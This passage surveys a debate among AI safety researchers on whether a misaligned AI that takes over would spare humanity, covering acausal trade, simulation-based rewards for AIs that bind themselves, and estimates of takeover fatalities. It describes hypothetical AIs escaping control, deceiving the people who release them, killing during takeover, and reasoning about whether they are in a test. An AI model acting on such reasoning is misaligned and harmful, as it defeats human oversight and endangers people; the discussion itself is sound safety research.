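Another of Dai's puzzles casts doubt on the claim that every agent would want to become updateless. A large population of updateless agents and a few causal ones are paired at random for the game in which each player can take $1 or give the other $3. No agent knows which kind its partner is. The updateless agents give, because most of their partners reason as they do. When two of them meet, each gets $3, but a causal agent that meets one also takes its own dollar and gets $4, so it has no obvious reason to become updateless. One reply was that an agent always benefits from being an exception that others mistake for one of themselves,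 but this only explains the causal agent's advantage and doesn't remove it.

Like Slepnev's argument about the successor, the argument from consistency gives an AI little reason to return to an earlier prior. If an AI became updateless only after learning that it had escaped human control, it could ignore later discoveries about whether anyone would reward it. But it would give no weight to worlds in which humans had kept control of it, unless it thought such worlds existed somewhere. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* argues that agents that stop updating too early are unlikely to become powerful. If so, a powerful AI is more likely to have become updateless late.

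## 2022 to 2025: what sparing humans costs an AI and who would pay

An updateless AI, or one that expects distant agents to choose as it does, still has no reason to spare humans unless someone makes it worthwhile. In 2022 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made this argument against people who hoped that a superintelligence with an advanced decision theory would leave humanity a few stars out of something like courtesy. Matolcsi wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* largely to answer Soares. Much of the debate since then has been about how much an AI gives up by sparing humans, and who would give it more in return.

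In Soares's variant of Newcomb's problem, a predictor named Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever she expects the agent to do. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind in the original problem takes both boxes here, because leaving it gains nothing. Similarly, the agent cooperates with a partner who would otherwise refuse to help, but exploits one who would help regardless.

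Humans dealing with an AI are likely to be partners of the second kind. Suppose an AI is locked in a computer, and a person will release it in return for half the universe. The AI gains by keeping its promise only if the person would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. A person who can't read the AI's mind has to guess whether it will keep its word. If they think there is a 50% chance that it will, they expect to get a quarter of the universe, and may decide that this is better than waiting for a rival lab to release its own AI. But they would release a dishonest AI for the same reason, and it would keep the whole universe instead of half.

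The AI has a motive to let people see that it is honest, but a stronger motive to fool them. Soares imagined it hiding a password in parts of its mind that only another superintelligence could understand. It could then cooperate with anyone who could read the password and betray everyone else. People who understood minds well enough to rule this out could probably build an AI that shared their values, and so wouldn't need the deal.

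Soares thought the AI could rule out even a slim chance that the people who released it had really been able to tell what it would do. Such a chance might otherwise persuade the AI to leave humans a single star, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. Ruling it out takes only about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, and the AI could study its makers' records and brains until it was sure that they had been looking in the wrong place to predict its behavior. This reason to spare humans would not last long, because it depends on a fact about humans that the AI can observe.

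A distant buyer might understand the AI better. But a buyer who wanted it to give humans half a universe would have to provide more than half a universe of paperclips, and could use the same resources to make a flourishing civilization at home. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepted the arguments against such large shares but thought they failed for tiny ones, between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, which would be enough to keep everyone alive.

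### The price of a delay

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an indifferent AI would burn living things for energy and enclose or dismantle the Sun, leaving the Earth to freeze. He also argued that it would have reason to stop humans from building a second superintelligence. In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guessed that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources from all this.

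Nearly all of Christiano's figure comes from delay. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill many people. Keeping the Earth livable might delay it by closer to a month than a year. Christiano considered the energy in living things negligible by comparison. A powerful AI could also guard against human interference with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

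Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, estimated that an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a hole so that light still reaches the Earth loses about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. This is a share of one star's light, so it isn't directly comparable to Christiano's figure, although the two numbers are close. As a share of everything within reach, using Soares's figure for a star, it is about 5 × 10⁻³⁴. The estimate also leaves out delay. Yudkowsky gives a smaller amount for human bodies alone. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, which is about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This excludes the much larger amount of energy that goes into growing their food.

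Delay loses the AI so much more because the universe is expanding. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that for each year an AI waits, three more galaxies move permanently out of its reach, about one part in five billion of the total. Expanding aliens would add to the loss by taking some of what the AI would otherwise have reached first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have reached Earth, and estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million. If aliens surrounded the AI at that distance, the loss could be about three times as large, because shrinking a region's radius by a small percentage shrinks its volume by about three times that percentage.

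In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt expected the delay to be less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and the AI to lose well under a billionth of its resources. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion, which falls within Christiano's range. Greenblatt thought that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might use a trillionth, as much as the AI would lose from a delay of less than two days.

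Greenblatt later suggested that an AI might lose about as much by uploading people as by keeping them alive in their bodies, since it would have to round them up either way. It could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, then pause while it moved everyone in. Once the AI had spread through space, giving the survivors even a whole star would be a tiny loss compared with that pause. None of these figures includes the risk the AI takes by leaving people alive while it is still fighting for control.

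### Why an AI might refuse a tiny price

A billionth of the reachable universe is still about 15 galaxies. A reader of Greenblatt's essay compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Unless the shopper wants variety, they will buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of their money on apples. An AI that cares slightly about humans might likewise compare them with whatever else it could do with a galaxy, and always choose another use.

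On Redwood Research's page for *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, so the reader expected it to slow its expansion for their sake. But at Ord's rate, it would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or around 25 billion stars, for each month of delay, so it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes.

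Greenblatt meant another kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a small share of its resources, however many it ends up with. Many people are like this, and even those who mostly judge choices by their total benefit probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Critics answered that this may be a human habit that a superintelligence wouldn't share. Yudkowsky argues that an AI whose training left it with a hundred different desires would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more energy.

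These objections weaken the case that an AI will spare humans out of kindness more than the case that it will do so in exchange for something. An AI that values every galaxy equally will accept any offer worth more to it than what it loses, just as the shopper will buy an apple if somebody gives them $6 to do it. But the buyer has to compensate it fully for the galaxies it loses through the delay, however small a share of the total they are.

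Some AIs would ask for much more in return for sparing humans. An impatient one might see a month's delay as losing more than a millionth of everything it wanted. Greenblatt notes that an AI like this is also less likely to take over, because by the time it succeeded it would have lost much of what it valued. Competition could make an AI lose even more by sparing humans. Christiano thought the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover was a conflict among AIs, in which being a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of the universe. An AI that slowed down alone might lose almost everything, though each would lose very little if they could all agree to slow down.

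An AI might also accept the argument and never act on it. Human organizations are bad at carrying out very small aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thought an AI might do better during a vast industrial expansion, but considered neglect possible.

### Other uses and better offers

Yudkowsky used the billionaire Bernard Arnault to argue that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion, but Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Readers replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. But he chose the causes himself, and $170 billion would pay for only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, far fewer than the number of things somebody might want. Another reader imagined a future AI explaining that if it preserved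 an Earth for humans, every generation of AI between humans and itself would want one too.

Buyers face the same sort of competition. In the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, Soares imagined an AI elsewhere that wants staples and offers to turn two planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI turns one into staples. If the paperclip AI could trade away as many planets as it liked at that rate, anyone who wanted to save humans would have to offer more than two planets for one, not just more than the planet was worth to the paperclip AI for its own use.

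Matolcsi doubted that such rivals could outbid people who cared about human survival. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up so much for any one of them. The AI could also accept both offers, since it can make staples anywhere, unless the rival who wanted staples objected to the delay. The dangerous rivals are those who want the AI to do something else with the humans.

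Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for humans as death. A critic in the same discussion agreed that buyers might exist but expected their wishes to vary. Some might prefer a perfect frozen record of humans to a population that had spent a million years in shelters. Others might want humans for study, or for a pleasant zoo that served the buyers' own purposes. An AI that didn't yet know who was bidding might do best to scan everyone and wait, because it could sell the scans to many kinds of buyer and rebuild the people later if anyone asked. It would lose only the buyers who insisted that people's lives continue without interruption.

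Greenblatt replied that most of those willing to trade on humans' behalf would be trying to satisfy the humans' own wishes. Many people regard being scanned without their consent as death, and keeping their bodies alive takes few additional resources. The critic thought beings capable of such trades might respect human choices only in the way people respect the choices of trees.

### Would anyone buy human survival?

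The buyers would be humans who kept control of their AI in some other history, or aliens who kept control of theirs. Whether they would trade depends on how much they value their last few galaxies. One participant in the debate with Soares thought a tiny fraction of the universe would satisfy nearly all their wishes. They would choose a certain utopia for 100 million people over a 1% chance of any future, however good, and a 99% chance of extinction. Someone with these preferences would lose little by giving up a few galaxies for a rescue. Soares guessed instead that one large universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since people can do more together than apart. On that view, giving up part of one universe to save part of another is a bad trade, even before counting the difficulty of arranging it.

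Matolcsi concedes that the trade makes no sense to someone who just adds up happy lives, because it gives up several planets to save one. But not everybody has to agree to it. If the eight billion people alive today divided the universe equally, 80 of them could provide one part in 100 million of it from their shares. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to raise one part in ten million.

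The model from the start helps estimate how long such an offer would give the AI a reason to spare humans. Suppose the buyers' universe is the same size as the AI's, and they offer one ten-millionth of it. If sparing humans delays the AI by a month at Ord's rate, it has a reason to spare them until the chance of receiving that share falls below about 1 in 6,000. If the delay loses the AI one part in 100 million of its universe, it no longer has that reason once the chance falls below 1 in 10.

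The buyers might also stop wanting to trade, as Nelson had warned. Matolcsi wanted to guard against this by making a promise now. A reader compared this to a child who resolves to spend all their future money on comic books and ignores the resolution as an adult. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money that way. The reader also raised a stronger objection, that even a hundred-millionth could feel like a real sacrifice. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person today partly because they run out of useful things to buy, but people who could turn every galaxy directly into what they valued most might never run out.

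Even generous buyers could find a way to be generous that uses fewer resources than trading with the AI. One critic of Matolcsi's plan would rather recreate the Earth, or simulate it, in the universe where humans had won. Soares pointed out that this also avoids the overhead of dealing with the AI. Only buyers who care about the particular people in the AI's power would still have a reason to trade with it. The reader on Redwood Research's page who gave the example of the stars thought that few aliens would be kind in this way, because they would have to regret the loss of humanity so much that a trillion happy beings somewhere else couldn't make up for it.

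### Selling to the neighbors

Soares thought that the AI was more likely to sell humans to aliens it eventually met. It could store scans of human brains using almost no resources, then exchange them through ordinary trade at the border between the two civilizations. After a long private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that the share of aliens who would rescue humans under a mutual agreement, rather than on a whim, was "not vanishingly small". Soares still expected any future humans got to be strange and not necessarily pleasant.

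A sale of this kind, unlike a deal with a distant universe, gives the AI a reason to spare humans that observation removes only slowly, because it might take the AI millions of years to establish that it had no neighbors. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar argument about reputation. An AI that killed its creators might find other superintelligences reluctant to trust it, and by the time it was sure that there were none, it would own so much that the Earth's atoms hardly mattered. Another reader doubted that other superintelligences would mind, because humans would have helped the AI whatever it did, and exploiting a partner like that is weak evidence of how the AI would treat an equal. The first reader replied that any agent that feared being mistaken for such a partner would take the exploitation into account.

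Neither motive clearly protects living people, because the buyers may be satisfied with scans of people and the neighbors may not care about reputation. An AI in a hurry could also kill everyone before it had considered either motive. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that an AI would be capable of acausal trade before its factories made the Earth unlivable, but is less sure that it would care about such trade by then.

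### Estimates of how many people would die

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt made rough estimates in a 2025 essay of what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. On average, about half the people then alive would die, and there was a 25% chance that everyone would be dead within 300 years as a result.

Industrial expansion accounts for much of this. Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive at 85%, and the chance that impatience, competition or neglect would defeat a slight motive at 20%. Together these give

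0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion because of a slight motive. The AI might also have a strong motive, or no interest in expanding quickly. After allowing for both, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

An AI that positively wanted to kill or alter people, perhaps because of some odd preference it had picked up in training, adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Violence during the takeover adds about 5 more, and would kill around a quarter of humanity on average if the expansion hadn't already killed everyone. In the 75% of cases where some people survive, Greenblatt expected about 35% to die, so the expected share of deaths is

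0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Trade is a large part of the reason for the 85%. When asked how much of the AI's slight motive would come from trade and how much from kindness, Greenblatt guessed 60% from trade and 40% from kindness. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough by itself to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. Greenblatt gave a 75% chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so, assuming the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

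If those two chances were independent and both conditions were certain to hold, an AI would have at least one of the motives about 84% of the time. With only an even chance that the conditions held, this would drop to about 59%. It would be lower still if the two motives tended to occur together. Greenblatt agreed that they probably would, since both depend on how commonly powerful minds care about the wishes of weaker ones. In the same comment, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

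Trade can do much less to prevent violence during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward for every person it killed, but if using nuclear weapons gave the AI even a slightly better chance of winning the whole universe, that chance would be worth far more to it than a few planets. An AI that had agreed to spare humanity could still kill billions of people before it was secure enough to keep the agreement.

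Others thought trade was far less likely to save humans. The critic who expected buyers to want frozen records said they would put the chance of trade saving people from something like death below 1% if they did not doubt their own reasoning. The reader on Redwood Research's page estimated a 5% to 10% chance that aliens would give the AI enough reason to spare humans, by either kind of trade. The reader put the chance that humans in other Everett branches, the parallel histories of quantum mechanics, would do so at only 1%. If humanity lost here, the reader thought, it would have survived in too few of those branches to have much to offer.

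## September 2024: a reward for AIs that bind themselves before they learn

In September 2024, Matolcsi described in detail, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, how the descendants of humans could reward an AI for sparing people in another history. Nelson's and Bostrom's ideas had a weakness, which was that the AI could wait until it knew whether it was in a simulation. Matolcsi addresses this by having the simulators reward only an AI that makes an irreversible promise before it finds out.

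The scheme starts with a history in which humans build an aligned AI, spread through much of the universe, and use a small fraction of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build a powerful AI. Each simulation has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over a planet but hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. If computers can't produce a convincing world, the simulators can use real planets. Life would evolve there under a shell of fake stars and build its own AI, while tiny robots monitored the planet.

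In some of these worlds, a misaligned AI takes over. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building a rival AI, but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. During that time it may interfere only as much as needed to keep them from wiping themselves out. It must change its code before it becomes much smarter or learns much more about the world.

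The simulators then use their own superintelligence to check the new code. If the promise is secure, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets, which it can use for almost anything except torturing sentient beings. If the AI harms people or starts investigating before it has bound itself, they stop it and give it, at most, a computer to run on. Investigating includes building successors that might see through the simulation, colonizing space on a large scale, and running calculations meant to strain the simulators' computers.

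The AI may find it hard to make a promise that its successors will keep, because it has to solve much the same problem that its makers failed to solve. The simulators let it take as long as it needs. Matolcsi thinks the AI loses little by solving the problem, since it would be wise to do so anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

Matolcsi would still give two planets to an AI that killed many people but permanently left some alive and free, or one that killed everyone but ran conscious copies of them. An AI that improved the Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind could get up to ten extra planets. The AI would have to guess these terms, but Matolcsi thinks this is similar to what it did in training, when it learned to predict which actions humans would reward.

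### Why one chance in eleven is enough

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and so values every planet equally. It thinks there is a probability q that it is in one of these simulations. If it is, binding itself earns it ten real planets. If it is in base reality, binding itself loses it one planet, the Earth. It should therefore bind itself if

10q > 1 − q,

which is true when q is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. In terms of the earlier model, b is 10 and c is 1, so the threshold c/(b + c) is 1/11. If sparing humans loses the AI more than a planet, for instance by delaying its expansion, the simulators have to raise the reward to match.

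Bostrom's paperclip maximizer took over because behaving well meant settling for a million paperclips instead of a universe. Under Matolcsi's proposal, the AI can conquer everything except the Earth, so a reward of a few planets is enough to make sparing it worthwhile.

A probability of 1/11 means one simulated AI for every ten real ones. For every ten planets the real AIs lose, the simulators give away ten. For an AI that counts planets, the deal is worthwhile whenever the simulators give away more planets in total than the real AIs lose, however many simulations the simulators run. A million simulations that give away ten planets each are worth the same to it as one that gives away ten million.

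Soares argued that the number of simulations is therefore irrelevant to the argument. Matolcsi agreed that this was true for an AI that reasons in this way, but doubted that the first AI to take over would be so sophisticated. It might simply consider whether it was probably in a simulation, and if there were many simulations, it would conclude that it was.

An AI that only wants to survive might accept a more demanding deal. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human values and would protect the old one. An AI that merely spared people would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harmed them needlessly would have at most a 25% chance. Suppose q is 1/2 and the AI is sure to survive in base reality if it keeps power. Harming people gives it at most a 62.5% chance of survival overall, and sparing them gives it 75%. Handing over power gives it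 95%, even with a 10% risk of destruction in base reality.

To avoid encouraging AIs to seize power just to collect this reward, Matolcsi would give at least as much to an AI that could have schemed against its makers but let them align it. Greenblatt objected that an AI open to such offers would attract many other simulators with demands. Matolcsi agreed that this would make humans less likely to get so much from it.

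### How the promise outlasts the doubt

Suppose q is 1/2 when the AI takes over. Binding itself has an expected value of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 planets, whereas investigating first has an expected value of zero because it forfeits the reward, so the AI changes its code. If no simulators then appear, q will fall toward zero, but the AI can no longer break its promise.

The scheme therefore doesn't require an updateless AI. Even an AI that always acts on its latest information will bind itself if it decides while q is still above 1/11.

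The danger is that the AI may already know too much by then. If the simulators refused to create conscious AIs, for example, any AI that was sure it was conscious would know it was in base reality. Matolcsi therefore accepts that the simulated AIs might be able to suffer, and wants the simulators to make sure each one ends up glad to have existed. The simulated people could be unconscious imitations, actors from outside, or real people who would receive a good afterlife.

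But this kindness also gives the AI information. An AI whose existence is constant misery can infer that no decent simulator would have created it, so it has no reason to spare anyone. Matolcsi would rather leave this gap in the scheme than create miserable AIs to close it, and he thinks a miserable AI is unlikely to arise.

The AI might also work out that its makers had almost no chance of building an aligned AI, and conclude that few people ever survived to run simulations. Matolcsi suggests several ways to keep an AI from relying on this conclusion. The simulators could include civilizations even less organized than ours, so that an AI with incompetent makers couldn't assume everyone else had failed too. They could simulate smaller universes, so that the AI would suspect the real one was much richer. They could also tamper with a simulated AI's thinking to make human success look hopeless,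 so that a real AI that reached the same conclusion couldn't trust it, though Matolcsi wasn't sure this would be ethical.

One commenter pointed out that the AI can't know how capable humans are without evidence, so the simulators could require it to bind itself before it looked for any. This would help only if the AI started out fairly ignorant. An AI that has learned from human writing will know a lot about its makers before it takes over.

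Some AIs might want things that the simulators would refuse to provide. If an AI loved hunting foxes, Matolcsi would offer it 30 planets of robot foxes instead of 10 planets of real ones. An AI that wanted to do something terrible to the people in its power might not accept any substitute, and then it would have no reason to bind itself.

### An AI that runs simulations of its own

An AI that wins could also run simulations. One commenter imagined it creating crude copies of its own early life that are just good enough to fool a young AI, and in which nobody rewards the AI for sparing humans. Suppose humans win in one history out of 100 and then run 1,000 simulations, while misaligned AIs win in the other 99 and run none. There are then 1,000 simulated AIs and 99 real ones, so a young AI should be about 91% sure that humans are simulating it.

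If each victorious AI runs 100 simulations, there are 9,900 more young AIs, and the chance that any given young AI is in a human-run simulation falls to about 1/11. If each victorious AI runs 1,000, as many as the humans do, the chance falls to about 1%, which is also how often humans win. Running more simulations doesn't help humans for long if the AIs can do the same.

This would work on an AI that considers only whether it is probably in a human simulation, but not on one that counts the planets it gains and loses. The threshold of 1/11 assumes that the AI loses a planet whenever humans aren't simulating it, but in another AI's simulation it has no real planet to lose. In the 100 histories, AIs that bind themselves gain 10,000 planets in the human simulations and lose 99 in base reality, with or without the extra 9,900 simulations.

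To change the young AI's decision, the victorious AIs would have to reward it for killing humans. Matolcsi argued that this would take the most resources, because they would have to offer more than the humans did. In the example, each victorious AI would have to offer about 100 planets so that AIs in its position could avoid losing one. An AI that valued every planet equally wouldn't do this. If both AIs wanted paperclips, the victorious AI would turn those planets into paperclips anyway, so the young AI would gain nothing from the offer.

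The tactic is more dangerous with an AI that only wants to survive, because a victorious AI could promise long lives to simulated copies of itself that refused to hand over power. Matolcsi acknowledged this and didn't know which side such an AI would choose, but thought it would probably at least spare humans, since it would give up so little by doing so.

The commenter argued more broadly that simulations can't improve humanity's bargaining position. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, Bob can expect to negotiate only a small slice, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. Humanity's share might keep people alive for a year rather than a billion years.

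Matolcsi and Greenblatt accepted that humanity's share depends on its chance of winning, but thought that even a small share could be enough. If humans win in one history out of 100 and offer a ten-millionth of their universe, the AI's expected reward is about a billionth of a universe, around 60 times what it would lose from a month's delay at Ord's rate. Habryka, another participant, described trade as a multiplier that can spread the benefits of success to other histories, but only if humans succeed in some of them.

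An AI might gain more by pleasing another species than by pleasing humans. One commenter imagined that ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of building a civilization with a friendly AI, while humans had a chance of only one in 10,000. In a related exchange about whether a civilization descended from crows might reward humans for treating crows well, Matolcsi doubted that it would care much about relatives that had never become intelligent. But humanity's descendants might include people who had lived through the danger and remembered fearing for their families.

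### Promises by people who aren't safe yet

Anyone able to run these simulations will no longer need rescuing. They would be giving something up for the sake of an outcome they know didn't happen to them, like someone who pays Omega after the coin has landed. Matolcsi feared that after a million years of safety, even the people who now want the deal most might decide that ten planets were worth more than one Earth. He wanted to promise in advance to overrule that judgment.

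Dai argued that nobody today can bind people after superintelligence arrives, and that those people will reward the AI only if they think it right. Dai compared the promise to a child's plan to spend a fortune on comic books. The scheme requires the AI to rewrite its code, but the people promising to reward it have no comparable way to bind themselves. Ben Pace, another commenter, knew adults who made such commitments to themselves, but said he wouldn't believe most people who claimed they would follow through.

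Anthony DiGiovanni asked why Dai's objection didn't also apply to someone who resolves to follow updateless decision theory. Dai replied that a future self would follow the theory only if it still seemed right, not because of an earlier resolution.

The AI doesn't have to be sure that people will keep their word. Suppose they would run one simulation for every real AI if they did. An AI that thinks there is a 50% chance they will keep their word should expect one simulated AI for every two real ones, so q is 1/3, well above 1/11. It would still bind itself if it thought the chance was better than one in ten. If the simulators planned to run ten times as many simulations, or to give the AI ten times as much in each, a chance of slightly more than one in 100 would be enough.

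Greenblatt thought that the promise mattered only in special cases. People who care about other histories as much as their own will give the reward when the time comes, whether or not they promised to, and so will people who are updateless. A causal reasoner has no reason to promise, because the promise can't affect distant civilizations. The promise matters most for evidential reasoners who care more about their own survival, since their promise is evidence that similar civilizations elsewhere will make one too.

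But Greenblatt also saw a reason the deal might need a promise. The AI loses most by sparing humans during its takeover and soon afterward, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilizations. If its decision doesn't depend on what future people will do, they have no reason to reward it. A promise that the AI could read and believe might persuade it before it could make such predictions.

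Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, warned that acausal trade might have dangers that nobody understood. He thought people should commit only to considering the scheme carefully once they were safe, and to carrying it out if it still looked good. Matolcsi worried that people who were no longer in danger would think carefully and decide not to pay, but he accepted the need for caution. The final promise was to remember how frightening the time of danger had been, and to spend a significant fraction of any future wealth on a scheme like this one unless people discovered a reason against it that nobody knew of in 2024.

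### An AI that ignores the argument

Matolcsi lists several ways the plan could fail. One is that the AI dismisses as ridiculous the idea of giving up a real planet for simulators it considers imaginary. An AI with so little imagination might not be able to plan a takeover. But Matolcsi noted that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception and would never take a simulation argument seriously, and an AI might be like them.

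Several commenters expected this. Yair Halberstadt said sparing humans was in the AI's interest only if it accepted a long series of assumptions, and that it could just decline to. Joachim Bartosik doubted that an AI would pay much attention to a promise it found in its training data, which would contain so much other nonsense. Matolcsi found this kind of objection persuasive, and thought most people in the discussion were too sure that an AI would behave like an ideal reasoner.

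Others thought only a gullible AI would accept. If it would give up a planet for simulators it had never seen, anyone could cheat it in the same way, and it would lose everything before it took over the world. A commenter called Ape in the coat compared the offer to a coin-toss bet proposed by someone who has already seen how the coin landed.

The simulators know something that the AI doesn't, but they don't profit from its ignorance. They give away more than the AI loses, and an AI that understood the arrangement would still want to take part. The AI in base reality ends up worse off, as someone who insures a house is worse off if it never burns down. A careful AI would still need a way to tell this offer from a fraudulent one, because it can't check that the simulators exist before it has to decide.

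### How many histories go well

Soares's main objection was that too few people would survive anywhere to trade for everyone else's survival. He thought that the outcome was probably already settled, though people didn't know which way, so a 20% chance of survival need not mean that humanity survives in 20% of Everett branches. He compared this to thinking there is a one in a billion chance that something can travel faster than light, which doesn't imply that one photon in a billion does.

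Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI alignment is easy enough for humans to solve. Humans survive in nearly all branches if it is and in almost none if it isn't. An AI that has taken over will probably conclude that alignment was hard, in which case very few survivors exist to offer it anything.

Soares illustrated this with a history that would have needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, to go well. The branches in which all 75 happen have a branch weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, meaning that they hold about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total quantum probability. An AI that values matter in proportion to branch weight would want 2⁷⁵ stars from the survivors for each star it gave up. With about 15 billion galaxies in reach and 100 billion stars in each, the survivors would have about 1.5 × 10²¹ stars. Even if they offered all of them, they could get only about a twenty-fifth of one star in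 return.

This number depends on how many stars are in reach. If one star is 10⁻²⁴ of the total, as Soares had assumed elsewhere, the survivors could trade for about 26 stars, and it would take roughly five more lucky events to leave them unable to get even one. Soares meant 75 to mark the point where survivors could no longer trade for a star, not to estimate humanity's actual odds.

Matolcsi argued that survivors in any civilization similar enough to ours could reward an AI for sparing us, even if their history diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares agreed that earlier divergence leaves more survivors, but argued that they would also have more doomed civilizations to rescue and less reason to favor ours. People from branches that diverged later would care more about us, but hardly any of them would have survived.

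Matolcsi also thought history was too chaotic for the odds to be so low even over a few years. For instance, a war over Taiwan could halt advanced chip production, or a country could legalize genetic enhancement and produce better researchers. Many such events could change the outcome without making alignment any easier.

Greenblatt based an argument on Soares's own career. Suppose Soares is 35, and that without him the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. If his work made less difference than that, he might do more good by buying mosquito nets. Whether he or a less gifted sibling was born depended on a little quantum randomness about 35 years ago. So a single quantum event could change the risk by around one in ten billion, or about four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵.

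Even events of the past ten years could matter. If a change in the weather had spared Soares an illness and given him one more week of work in a 20-year career, the same reasoning would put the effect at about one in ten trillion. Greenblatt admitted that the argument was untidy, because it averages over worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard. The AI wins in the worlds where alignment is hard, and Soares's work might make far less difference there.

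Soares replied that even if everything were already determined, people who didn't know the outcome would still have reason to try. He agreed that 75 quantum events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save a doomed Earth, since they could change who was born. He guessed that 75 events starting in 2024 wouldn't be enough, but he hadn't thought about it in detail. He said it would be far too late if people waited until they could hear the AI's factories approaching.

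By the end, the disagreement was mostly about how similar the rescuers had to be to the people they rescued. But if survivors had a branch weight of only one in ten billion, which was Greenblatt's figure, they would have to give up about a sixth of their universe to compensate the AI for a month's delay, and they couldn't compensate it for a delay of more than about six months. Greenblatt agreed that trade would be difficult at those odds. Matolcsi's scheme requires survivors to be much more common.

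### What Soares conceded

Soares also objected that survivors wouldn't know which AIs to reward, because misaligned AIs might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or any number of other things. Another commenter calculated that if it took 100 bits to describe an AI's goal, simulating every possible AI would take more resources than anyone could ever have.

Matolcsi answered that the survivors could choose goals at random, in proportion to how common each goal is. If there are 1,000 equally common goals, one in 1,000 real AIs wants gold obelisks, and so does one in 1,000 of the AIs that get a reward. An AI that wants obelisks therefore has the same chance of being in a simulation as it would if every AI wanted them.

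Soares thought that the survivors would still waste most of their efforts on AIs and civilizations that had never existed. He compared them to someone studying gas that had spread through a box from one corner. That person could easily invent a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backward. Likewise, for each real civilization that had fallen, the survivors might have to consider 2⁵⁰ that merely looked plausible. Even if one branch in a billion survived, the combined odds would be about 2⁻⁸⁰, too low for the survivors to obtain a star by trade.

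Matolcsi replied with a story about two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in base reality, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation run by aliens. God tells both that no other AIs exist, and that only the simulated one will earn ten planets by giving up one. Neither can tell whether it is the simulated one, so both should give up a planet. The aliens therefore influence the real AI without knowing anything about it.

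Soares thought God's announcement hid the difficulty. He argued that a real AI could reason that its world follows from the laws of physics, while simulators would have had to pick that world out of a vast number of plausible ones, so it should be almost certain that it is real. Matolcsi answered that the AI would find it just as hard as the simulators to tell which worlds would really arise. It knows that its makers have two eyes and that their planet has a certain gravity, but not whether such details are more common in base reality or in simulations.

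If humans win half the time and run two simulations after each win, 100 histories contain 50 real AIs that have taken over and 100 simulated ones. An AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. Details that are equally likely in both cases shouldn't change that estimate.

The two agreed to settle the matter with a $100 bet and a panel of three judges. Soares conceded the point while they were working out the terms in private. He called his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect" and accepted that the simulators could find realistic cases by watching for alien species in their own territory that were about to release a misaligned AI. Even if the simulators had to guess, misaligned AIs should accept the deal as long as the simulations were convincing, because on average they would end up controlling more. The exception would be if an AI could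 tell that simulated AIs tended to have different goals from real ones.

Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much, because an ideal reasoner could notice tiny flaws in most simulations and, if it found none, would infer that it was in base reality. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool, but he thought this no longer mattered much if the simulators could use real aliens on real planets.

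The concession removed the objection that survivors couldn't direct their payments to the right AIs, but it didn't make survivors any more common. Soares also still thought the scheme was an elaborate version of selling humans to neighboring aliens. The simulators could introduce themselves to a misaligned AI, buy its makers for one star and give the makers a second star to live around, instead of hiding from the AI and then rewarding it with two stars for giving one to its makers.

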